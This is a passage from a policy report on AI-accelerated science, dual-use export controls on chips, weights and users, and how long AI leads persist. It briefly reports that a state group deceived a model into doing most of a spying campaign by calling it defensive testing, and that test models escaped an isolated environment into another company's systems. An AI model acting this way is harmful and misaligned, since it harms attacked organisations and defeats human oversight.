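The paper also records a disagreement about whether AI will speed up science much. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of fitting the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which researchers might then keep for longer. Sceptics add that science has become less efficient as the number of papers has grown. Optimists answer that AI can connect distant fields and already predicts the results of some experiments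 better than people do.

Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements. OpenAI has a commercial interest in their conclusion. Microsoft's goal, the submarine example and the century-in-a-decade claim all amount to a speed-up of about ten times, but none is a measured rate.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, makes a similar case, though not an independent one, since Jason Pruet is an author of both papers. It describes defence planning as relying on two clocks, one for the pace of weapons development and one for the pace of science. A planner who orders a missile meant to serve until late in the century has to guess what science will make possible by then. If science suddenly speeds up, the guess will be wrong and the missile may be obsolete long before its planned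 retirement.

The paper tests this by comparing AI results with what an analyst would have forecast ten or fifteen years earlier. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, predictions would not have matched those of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. Faster computers alone would not have produced that gain until 2045. In materials science, AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds when other methods were finding about 2,500 a year.

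### Which steps AI shortens

All three advances were made on computers and built on slow work that people had already done. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and FourCastNet was trained on decades of weather records. The new compounds are only predicted to be stable, and a chemist still has to make each one and test whether it works as tank armour. Research that lacks such data, for example on how a new weapon behaves in combat, may not speed up in the same way.

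AI probably shortens the search for ideas most. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* cites research by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans showing that discovery slows by more than 50% on average when the scientists who know the different ideas behind an important materials innovation are several contacts apart. An AI model trained on all the relevant fields can combine those ideas without the scientists having to meet.

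AI also makes it affordable to test ideas that are unlikely to work. In the Los Alamos paper's example, six mathematicians on $20,000 a month might at best produce one promising new approach to factoring a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand approaches for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents each, an AI attempt would be equally good value even if its chance of success were one three-millionth of the human team's.

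This calculation works only if checking each idea costs almost nothing. Testing a thousand ideas with $10,000 experiments would cost $10 million. Codebreaking meets the condition well, although the attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost roughly $100,000. That is far more than a few hundred dollars but much less than the six mathematicians would cost. The paper puts the design of shaped charges, which focus an explosion to pierce armour, and the detection of undersea vehicles in the same class. They fit less well, because testing them eventually requires setting off a charge or going to sea.

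Simulation can replace some physical tests, mostly where earlier tests have shown how far to trust it. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons since 1992 without a test explosion, partly by using simulations that it could check against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics and computational biology will speed up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

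Suppose a new weapon takes twelve years: two to find the idea, two for design and simulation, three for testing, and five for building it and training its users. If AI makes the first two steps ten times as fast, they take under five months instead of four years, but the whole project still takes nearly eight and a half years. Halving the testing time as well would bring the total down to about seven. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories and fissile material, so faster physicists would have helped only to a limited extent. An attack on a cipher, by contrast, consists almost entirely of thinking and computing, so a tenfold speed-up there could shorten the work nearly tenfold.

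If a government with good AI finds many possible weapons, it could pick those that are quick to test and cheap to build over one that would take twelve years. Attackers may benefit more from this than owners of large, old systems, which are slow to change. Even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

The war in Ukraine shows how much damage cheap systems can do to expensive ones. Pruet and colleagues cite it as a case where digital operations and unmanned systems together undermined assumptions about how well large weapons platforms survive. Ukraine had almost no navy left, yet it used missiles and explosive drone boats to push much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea, much as other countries bought anti-ship missiles instead of carriers to counter a fleet. However, people steered most of the boats remotely, so the campaign is better evidence for the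 military value of cheap electronics and quick adoption than for AI as a source of new military science.

There is no such evidence yet for a tenfold speed-up of weapons research. As of November 2025, the Los Alamos paper identified no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. The closest thing to one is the set of weaknesses that AI found in working encryption a year later, and these came from the kind of research where ideas are easiest to check.

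Official targets are also more modest. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes the Genesis Mission, an American programme to connect AI, supercomputers and quantum technologies across the Department of Energy's national laboratories. National security is among the programme's priorities, and it aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. If the pace of science rose steadily to twice its present level over that time, the decade would bring about fifteen years of progress at today's pace, compared with a hundred in the submarine example.

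Armed forces that take a decade to modify a warhead would still struggle to keep up with fifteen years of progress in ten years. They may also be slow to use AI even when it works. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared them to someone sitting in front of a feast with his jaw wired shut. According to the Los Alamos paper, much American defence work goes without the most powerful models because computing infrastructure is lacking and procurement is slow. AI can help write the procurement documents, but officials still have to approve them.

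## How far dual-use controls can be applied to general-purpose AI

Governments have long tried to keep useful technology away from foreign armies without ruining the civilian trade in it, usually through export controls. Exporters need a licence to send a listed item abroad, and officials can refuse it if they expect a military or otherwise harmful use. These controls can lengthen a lead by slowing the technology's spread, but they do not stop the government that issues the licences from using the technology in its own weapons.

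For a dual-use control to work, officials must be able to describe the item precisely enough to list it. They also need a way to tell military from civilian use, or they have to block both. Someone has to be able to stop the item, for example at a port, a factory or a DNA supplier's order desk. The burden on civilians has to be light enough for companies and voters to tolerate it for years. Uranium enrichment centrifuges meet these conditions fairly well. AI models meet them poorly, because a person can use the same model to draft a contract or plan a cyberattack.

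### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly its owner could convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

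When a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely to catch a cheat. If the technology is also widely used, that examination exposes many unrelated secrets. Arms control is therefore most difficult for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone."

A technology can become easier or harder to control as its military and civilian versions change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The two countries then agreed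 on missile limits without inspections. Military and civilian spacecraft, however, became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe report strong support for their theory in 23 of 29 historical cases, although they judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. They left out cryptology because it supports weapons rather than being one. The table below places it by inference from their remark that most excluded technologies would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

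| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | International limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biology since 1953 | Low | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | Ban on weapons, with no system of verification |
| Encryption | Low | High | No arms control treaty |
| AI | Low | High and rising | None, and Vaynman and Volpe expect none |

An export control is easier to set up than a treaty because a government can restrict its own companies without inspecting anyone else's. But if military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, a licensing officer still has to guess what the buyer will do, and if the technology is highly integrated, every refusal blocks some ordinary business.

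### Nuclear controls and fissile material

Nuclear controls focus on fissile material and the equipment for making it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce all of these grades. An inspector therefore cannot tell what a plant is for by looking at the machines, but can measure the uranium's enrichment.

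The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets countries without nuclear weapons produce fissile material as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency can check it. The agency's inspectors count, weigh, sample and seal the material. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough to make a bomb.

States accepted these inspections partly because a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the officials mentioned only nuclear secrets and saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

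The regime has not stopped every determined government. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. But the controls force a would-be nuclear power to hide large plants or break openly with the treaty, and they barely affect most civilian industries.

### Biology since the H5N1 papers

Biologists need far less material than bomb-makers, because organisms multiply. Governments have therefore tried to control dangerous experiments as well as dangerous organisms.

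Modern American oversight grew out of a dispute over bird flu. By late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 influenza so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details. In 2012 it recommended publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full. In *The Fauci factor*, the critic Wain-Hobson (2026) complains that senior American health officials defended the work in a newspaper before the papers came out, although nobody had weighed its risks against its benefits.

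The United States has replaced its rules several times since, most recently in July 2026. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy starts from the possible consequences of the research. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that could seriously harm society and is intended or likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Scientists and their institutions must attest that a project does not meet this definition, and a single independent board reviews cases for all federal agencies.

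Defining danger by consequences covers new or modified organisms that may not be on any list, but it requires someone to predict an experiment's result before it is done. The policy also works mainly through government funding. According to the policy text quoted in Jones Day (2026), stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences does not prohibit funding for biology that uses AI. A group of officials will follow developments in the field, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the restrictions do apply when researchers plan to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. Having the design alone therefore does not trigger the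 funding ban.

Companies that make DNA to order can stop some designs at the same point. They have usually compared orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, but an AI system might design a harmful sequence that resembles none of them. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that a federal standard due on 13 October 2026 told the companies to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. At the start of October, the government had not yet issued its promised guidance on recognising them.

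### The failure of encryption export controls

Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. For much of that decade, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a 40-bit key in eight days. American customers could buy software with 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many possible values.

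In 1994 American officials allowed the export of a book containing the source code of encryption programs, but refused to allow the same code on a disk. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it without a licence. A judge accepted that source code was speech under the American constitution, and a panel of appeal judges ruled for him in 1999. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before that court ruled.

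American companies complained that foreign customers would buy strong encryption from somebody else. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, attribute the failure of the US export controls to this commercial pressure and to the spread of cryptographic knowledge through publications and open-source software. Officials could easily define which encryption was controlled, since key length is a number, but they had no practical way to stop people from copying it. The harm to civilian users grew as trade moved onto the internet, and some of it outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

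### The exemption for basic research

Both American policy and international export rules largely exempt basic research. According to Physics Today, American officials in the early 1980s used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Scientific societies protested, and in 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development.

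Under NSDD-189, a federal agency that wants to keep federally funded fundamental research secret has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Otherwise the directive allows no restrictions on that research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes" (White House, 1985). Critics noticed at once that this exception left room for other controls, including the export laws that had caused the dispute.

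The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, similarly exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research" from its controls on technology. It defines such research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim, so people can dispute whether a project qualifies by disputing its purpose. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his H5N1 paper to an American journal. He got the licence but argued that the work was exempt as basic research. A court rejected his argument in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he was right.

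An AI system that can prove theorems on request makes purpose even harder to judge. If one researcher asks it for a faster way to break a cipher and another asks about the symmetries of lattices, both could receive the same theorem, although only the second request looks like basic research. There may also be less time for review. An agency can review a grant proposal months before any results exist, but a model may produce an important result the same day somebody asks for it.

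NSDD-189 would not cover much of this work, because it concerns federally funded research and a company can pay for a search in its own data centre. The government also generally cannot classify what the company finds, because American classification mostly covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. The exceptions include nuclear weapons data and some patent applications. This is partly why the companies were the first to decide what to do with the encryption weaknesses of 2026.

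The exemption still makes sense for results that are already public, since nobody can recall a published theorem. Protecting a secret theorem may also achieve little if a rival's model can find it again. When American physicists withheld a measurement of carbon in 1940, German scientists had to repeat the experiment and got it wrong. A rival with a good AI system could search for a missing proof many times and check each attempt by computer. The old assumption that military use comes long after a basic result is also harder to defend. It was reasonable for fission, which needed enormous plants, but in cryptanalysis the result may be nearly all an attacker needs, so any useful control has to come earlier, when somebody decides what to ask the AI or who gets to use it.

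### American rules on AI models and chips

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, usable in a wide range of contexts and containing at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

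Regulators could not measure most of this before a model existed, so the order used an interim threshold based on the amount of computing used in training. Companies had to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, but they did not need a licence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

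A week earlier, Biden's Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The rule again used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it exempted weights that the developer had published. It also sorted countries into three groups. A group of 18 close allies faced the fewest restrictions, while most other countries were limited in how much American computing power they could buy.

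Allies in the middle group and chip companies objected. The American semiconductor industry's association complained that the rule covered many mainstream products regardless of their use (SIA, 2025). The association had an obvious commercial interest, but it fairly described what happens when a control covers hardware rather than purpose. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rescission also removed the control on model weights.

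The Commerce Department tried controlling access to particular models in June 2026. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the company's Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Officials had heard that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

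The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no software or technology was transferred. An American company with employees in Canada sued over the loss of access. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks what a company exports when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. It might be the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself, but the weights stay on the server.

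Chip controls have lasted longer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with varying strictness. In January 2026 it began judging licence applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change implemented President Trump's offer to allow such sales in return for a 25% fee to the US government (Pillsbury, 2026).

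A rule in force since 19 November 2026 also covers remote use of chips. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries. The requirement can apply to chips already installed if a data centre later takes on such customers. The rule also requires licences, with exceptions, for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The rule faces the same legal doubt as the June letter. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but that Congress has not passed the bill.

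The threshold in the new rule is 12 million units of "total processing performance". One H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which counts as about 15,800 units (1,979 × 8), so the threshold equals roughly 750 of these chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, 750 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A customer who stays below the threshold can do a lot with existing models but cannot train a very large one in a reasonable time. Customers cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting a training run between sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

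The rule makes an exception for computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The exception is meant to restore distinguishability by separating out one plainly civilian use. It helps only with systems that do nothing else, and a data centre's owner may struggle to check what customers run. The rule classes even these shopping tools as "super intelligence", so its terminology doesn't help in judging danger either.

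### What each control can stop

By December 2026, American export rules covered advanced chips and large-scale remote use of them, but no longer listed model weights. The government had shown in June that it was also willing to restrict users. Controls can also apply to outputs, the answers, programs or designs a model produces.

| Control on | What it can stop or slow | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
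| Chips | Training large models and running them for many users | Smuggled or foreign-made chips, and work that needs few chips |
| Weights | Legal transfer of a closed model | Published models, models that rivals train themselves, and remote use |
| Users | Access by people or countries that the provider excludes | False identities, and anyone with their own copy |
| Outputs | Particular dangerous answers or products | Requests that look harmless, and dangers nobody has learned to recognise |

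The main difficulty for controls on weights is that some developers publish their models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. An export control on American weights would have protected the closed models' lead for a while, but it could not have removed anyone's access to Kimi K3.

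The same model is also hard to restrict through chip controls. If each parameter takes up half a byte, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, the combined memory of 18 H100 chips. In practice it would need somewhat more chips, but still far fewer than 750. A government that cannot train a leading model may be able to run a good one on hardware it already owns.

Controls on users can be more precise, at least for models that stay on the company's servers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving outputs with both harmless and harmful uses only to verified users. A hospital microbiologist could then get an answer that the system would refuse to give an anonymous user. This addresses a weakness of filters, which can check a request but not the purpose behind it. A Chinese state-sponsored group exploited that weakness in 2025 by telling Anthropic's model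 that the work was defensive security testing. The model then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

Verification would make such a lie harder to tell, though a capable intelligence service could steal an account or set up a front company. Verification also works better for some subjects than for others. Few people have a legitimate need for instructions to make a pandemic virus more contagious, but thousands of programmers need help finding security flaws. A defender who wants to repair a flaw often asks for the same thing as an attacker who wants to use it.

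Restricting foreign users may also lead them to stop relying on the supplier. After the June shutdown, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own satellite navigation systems and Russia revived its old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

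All four controls mainly restrict what reaches outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had got out of a supposedly isolated environment and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. An export licence requirement would not have prevented this, because the incident did not involve an export.

### Whether AI is too general to control

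*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that nobody can restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the two are the same technology used in different settings. It contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where enrichment separates civilian from military material. Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, but the two views are largely compatible, because the plants are alike even though the finished material differs. AI has no equivalent of an enrichment level, since nobody can tell from the size of a model or the number of chips whether the model plans deliveries for a supermarket or an army.

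*The Tragedy of Productivity* is less convincing when it says that AI has low barriers to entry. That may be true of using a model or adapting a small one, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of building the most advanced models has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them.

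This concentration is the best argument for controlling chips. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and officials can count them and trace their owners. Supporters can also point out that nuclear controls depended on finding a scarce ingredient, not on restricting knowledge of physics, and that advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to such an ingredient.

Chips differ from fissile material in two ways. First, better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given task, while the amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb does not shrink much from year to year. A threshold of 750 chips may therefore allow much more in 2028 than it does now. Second, chips have far more civilian uses than enriched uranium. Denying them to a country holds back its hospitals and shops as well as its army, so a strict chip control is closer to a partial economic embargo than to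 a licence for a dangerous item.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises the assumption that a system's danger depends mainly on how much computing went into it. It proposes defining a weapon by intent, demonstrated capability and the laws of war, and testing systems repeatedly against adversaries. These criteria would be more closely related to actual harm than computing is. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme, for example, used a model that already existed, so a training threshold would not have revealed which project would break it. But officials can test a capability only after somebody has built it, and they can seldom observe intent. They can apply a computing threshold before training starts, although it is a crude measure.

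A narrow rule can cover specific dangerous outputs of a general-purpose model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wants legislation aimed at AI capabilities that could help cause a global mass-casualty event with a pathogen, while leaving most biological AI free to develop. Such a rule has a clear target, would restrict little civilian use, and could also be enforced through DNA suppliers. It would do little about an army that uses ordinary AI to repair vehicles faster or sort satellite pictures, and Ding and Dafoe expect AI's largest military effects to come from uses like these.

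The outlook for a treaty is worse. Inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems to tell what they were for, and Vaynman and Volpe think states would refuse because that access would also reveal too much about other weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what they possess. Other governments could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done, and only if they noticed it. They would probably notice an attack on a power grid, but a country might not learn for years that a rival had broken its codes.

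## How long a lead lasts and whether it can widen

Export controls and secrecy can give a front-runner more time, but the value of that time depends on how fast the technology is advancing. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a front-runner can make as much progress in three months as it otherwise would in two and a half years.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that a lead could give one project a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even without a sudden jump in AI. He assumed a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates the argument that a thirty-year lead in technology was probably not enough to dominate everyone else for much of history, but probably has been since the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, thirty years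 of progress would take between three years and about four months, and leads of that length are fairly common today.

The model multiplies the lead by the speed-up to give the gap in years of ordinary progress. A three-month lead equals 2.5 years of ordinary progress at ten times the ordinary pace and 7.5 years at thirty times. A thirty-year gap would require a speed-up of 120 times.

The thirty-year figure is a rough guess. Kokotajlo imagined sending 1939 Germany back to 1910, where its forces would have outclassed everyone else's. One critic replied that the tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because the 1910 economy could not have supplied them.

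The model also leaves out construction time. Three months could be long enough to break a cipher and read a rival's messages, but not to build a fleet of submarines.

### When rivals speed up too

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in it. He had assumed that a project could keep the same lead in calendar time while everybody's research accelerated. But when rivals' research speeds up, they take less time to match the leader's discoveries.

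He compares two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each project uses only its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public discoveries act like a strong wind pushing both cars at once. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly, and the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

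Suppose a front-runner is three months ahead at the ordinary pace when its research suddenly becomes ten times as fast. The size of its lead a year later depends mostly on what the rival has done.

| What the rival does | Gap after a year, in ordinary progress | Time the rival needs to cover that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up tenfold at the same moment | 3 months | 9 days |
| Speeds up tenfold three months later, on reaching the same level | 2.5 years | 3 months |
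| Speeds up fivefold at the same moment | 5.25 years | Just over a year |
| Does not speed up | 9.25 years | 9.25 years |

The simple multiplication gives the right gap only if the rival follows the same path three months later. If everyone can buy the tools behind the speed-up, the multiplication greatly overstates the gap. If only the front-runner has them, it understates the gap, and the lead also grows in calendar time.

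Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. For a project that produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive advantage was likely if a single company did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start, but he did not derive that figure.

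### How knowledge reaches rivals

Publishing a discovery gives it to every rival at once, and AI developers have become more careful about what they publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who admitted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but thought that revealing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap.

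A thief who copies a finished model gets the result of all its training. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the published weights of Kimi K3 at about 1.56 terabytes. A closed model of that size would fit on a portable drive. Running it is harder, since one recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. Stolen weights also do not include instructions for training the next model, so the thief may soon fall behind again.

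Kokotajlo expected spying to speed up much less than AI research, because spying depends partly on people working their way into positions of trust. If the leader's research ran ten times faster than normal, a rival that relied on one theft a year could then fall behind by up to ten years of ordinary progress between thefts. But AI may speed up hacking more than it speeds up human spying, and a hacker does not need a trusted position to copy a file.

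Employees who change jobs take with them their knowledge of which approaches worked and which experiments failed, even if their former employer forbids them to take documents. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI.

A rival can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers owe much of their recent progress to distillation, although several deny it. In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. American developers have responded by strengthening their defences and hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning. They can prevent distillation completely by keeping a model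 to themselves, but then they cannot sell access to it.

None of these measures stops independent discovery, which ended GCHQ's secret lead in public-key cryptography after about four years. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the laboratory behind Kimi K3 scaled up known methods in areas such as data, algorithms and training environments. If that is right, better secrecy would have delayed the model only a little, but a chip shortage might have delayed it a lot.

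### Measured gaps between AI developers

Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed models that the public can use. This is a rough substitute for comparing countries, since the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first public closed model to reach the same score on a combined index. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

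The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by another 29 days because no better open model followed. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day and drops when somebody releases a better open model. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

The gap appears to be wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the leading open model, GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. In May, ten weeks before Kimi K3 was released, Anthropic's chief executive,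 Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

A model can lag by some months without performing much worse. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a test in which models broke into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make at least five times as many attempts with the weaker model.

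Other evidence suggests that the usual figures are too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so the private results are probably more accurate. Smaller organisations are further behind because they cannot run the largest open models. On one index, the best model scored about 63, while the best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 40.

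There is no reliable trend either. In September 2026 Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that closed models were 4.4 months ahead in the length of tasks they could complete. It calculated that this length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. More recent reporting by Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could instead widen to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and finding distillation harder.

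yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, like Raschka, measures the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. That is not quite the same as a lead over rivals today. Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368 on Raschka's index in December, and nobody knows when an open model will match it.

### Unreleased models and the pace at Anthropic

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Suppose a company uses a finished model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival matches it three months after the release. The public gap is three months, but the company had the capability six months before its rival.

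The rival may also use its models privately before releasing them. If it does so for two months, the true lead in this example is four months rather than six. So unreleased models make the true lead larger only if the leader keeps its models private for longer than the rival does.

Anthropic had strong unreleased models in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October and were still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November. By then, the first had existed for at least three months. No comparable public information exists on Chinese developers' unreleased models, but the gap is probably wider than public scores suggest.

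METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

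The estimate rests mainly on scores from a combined benchmark index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included the latest internal models.

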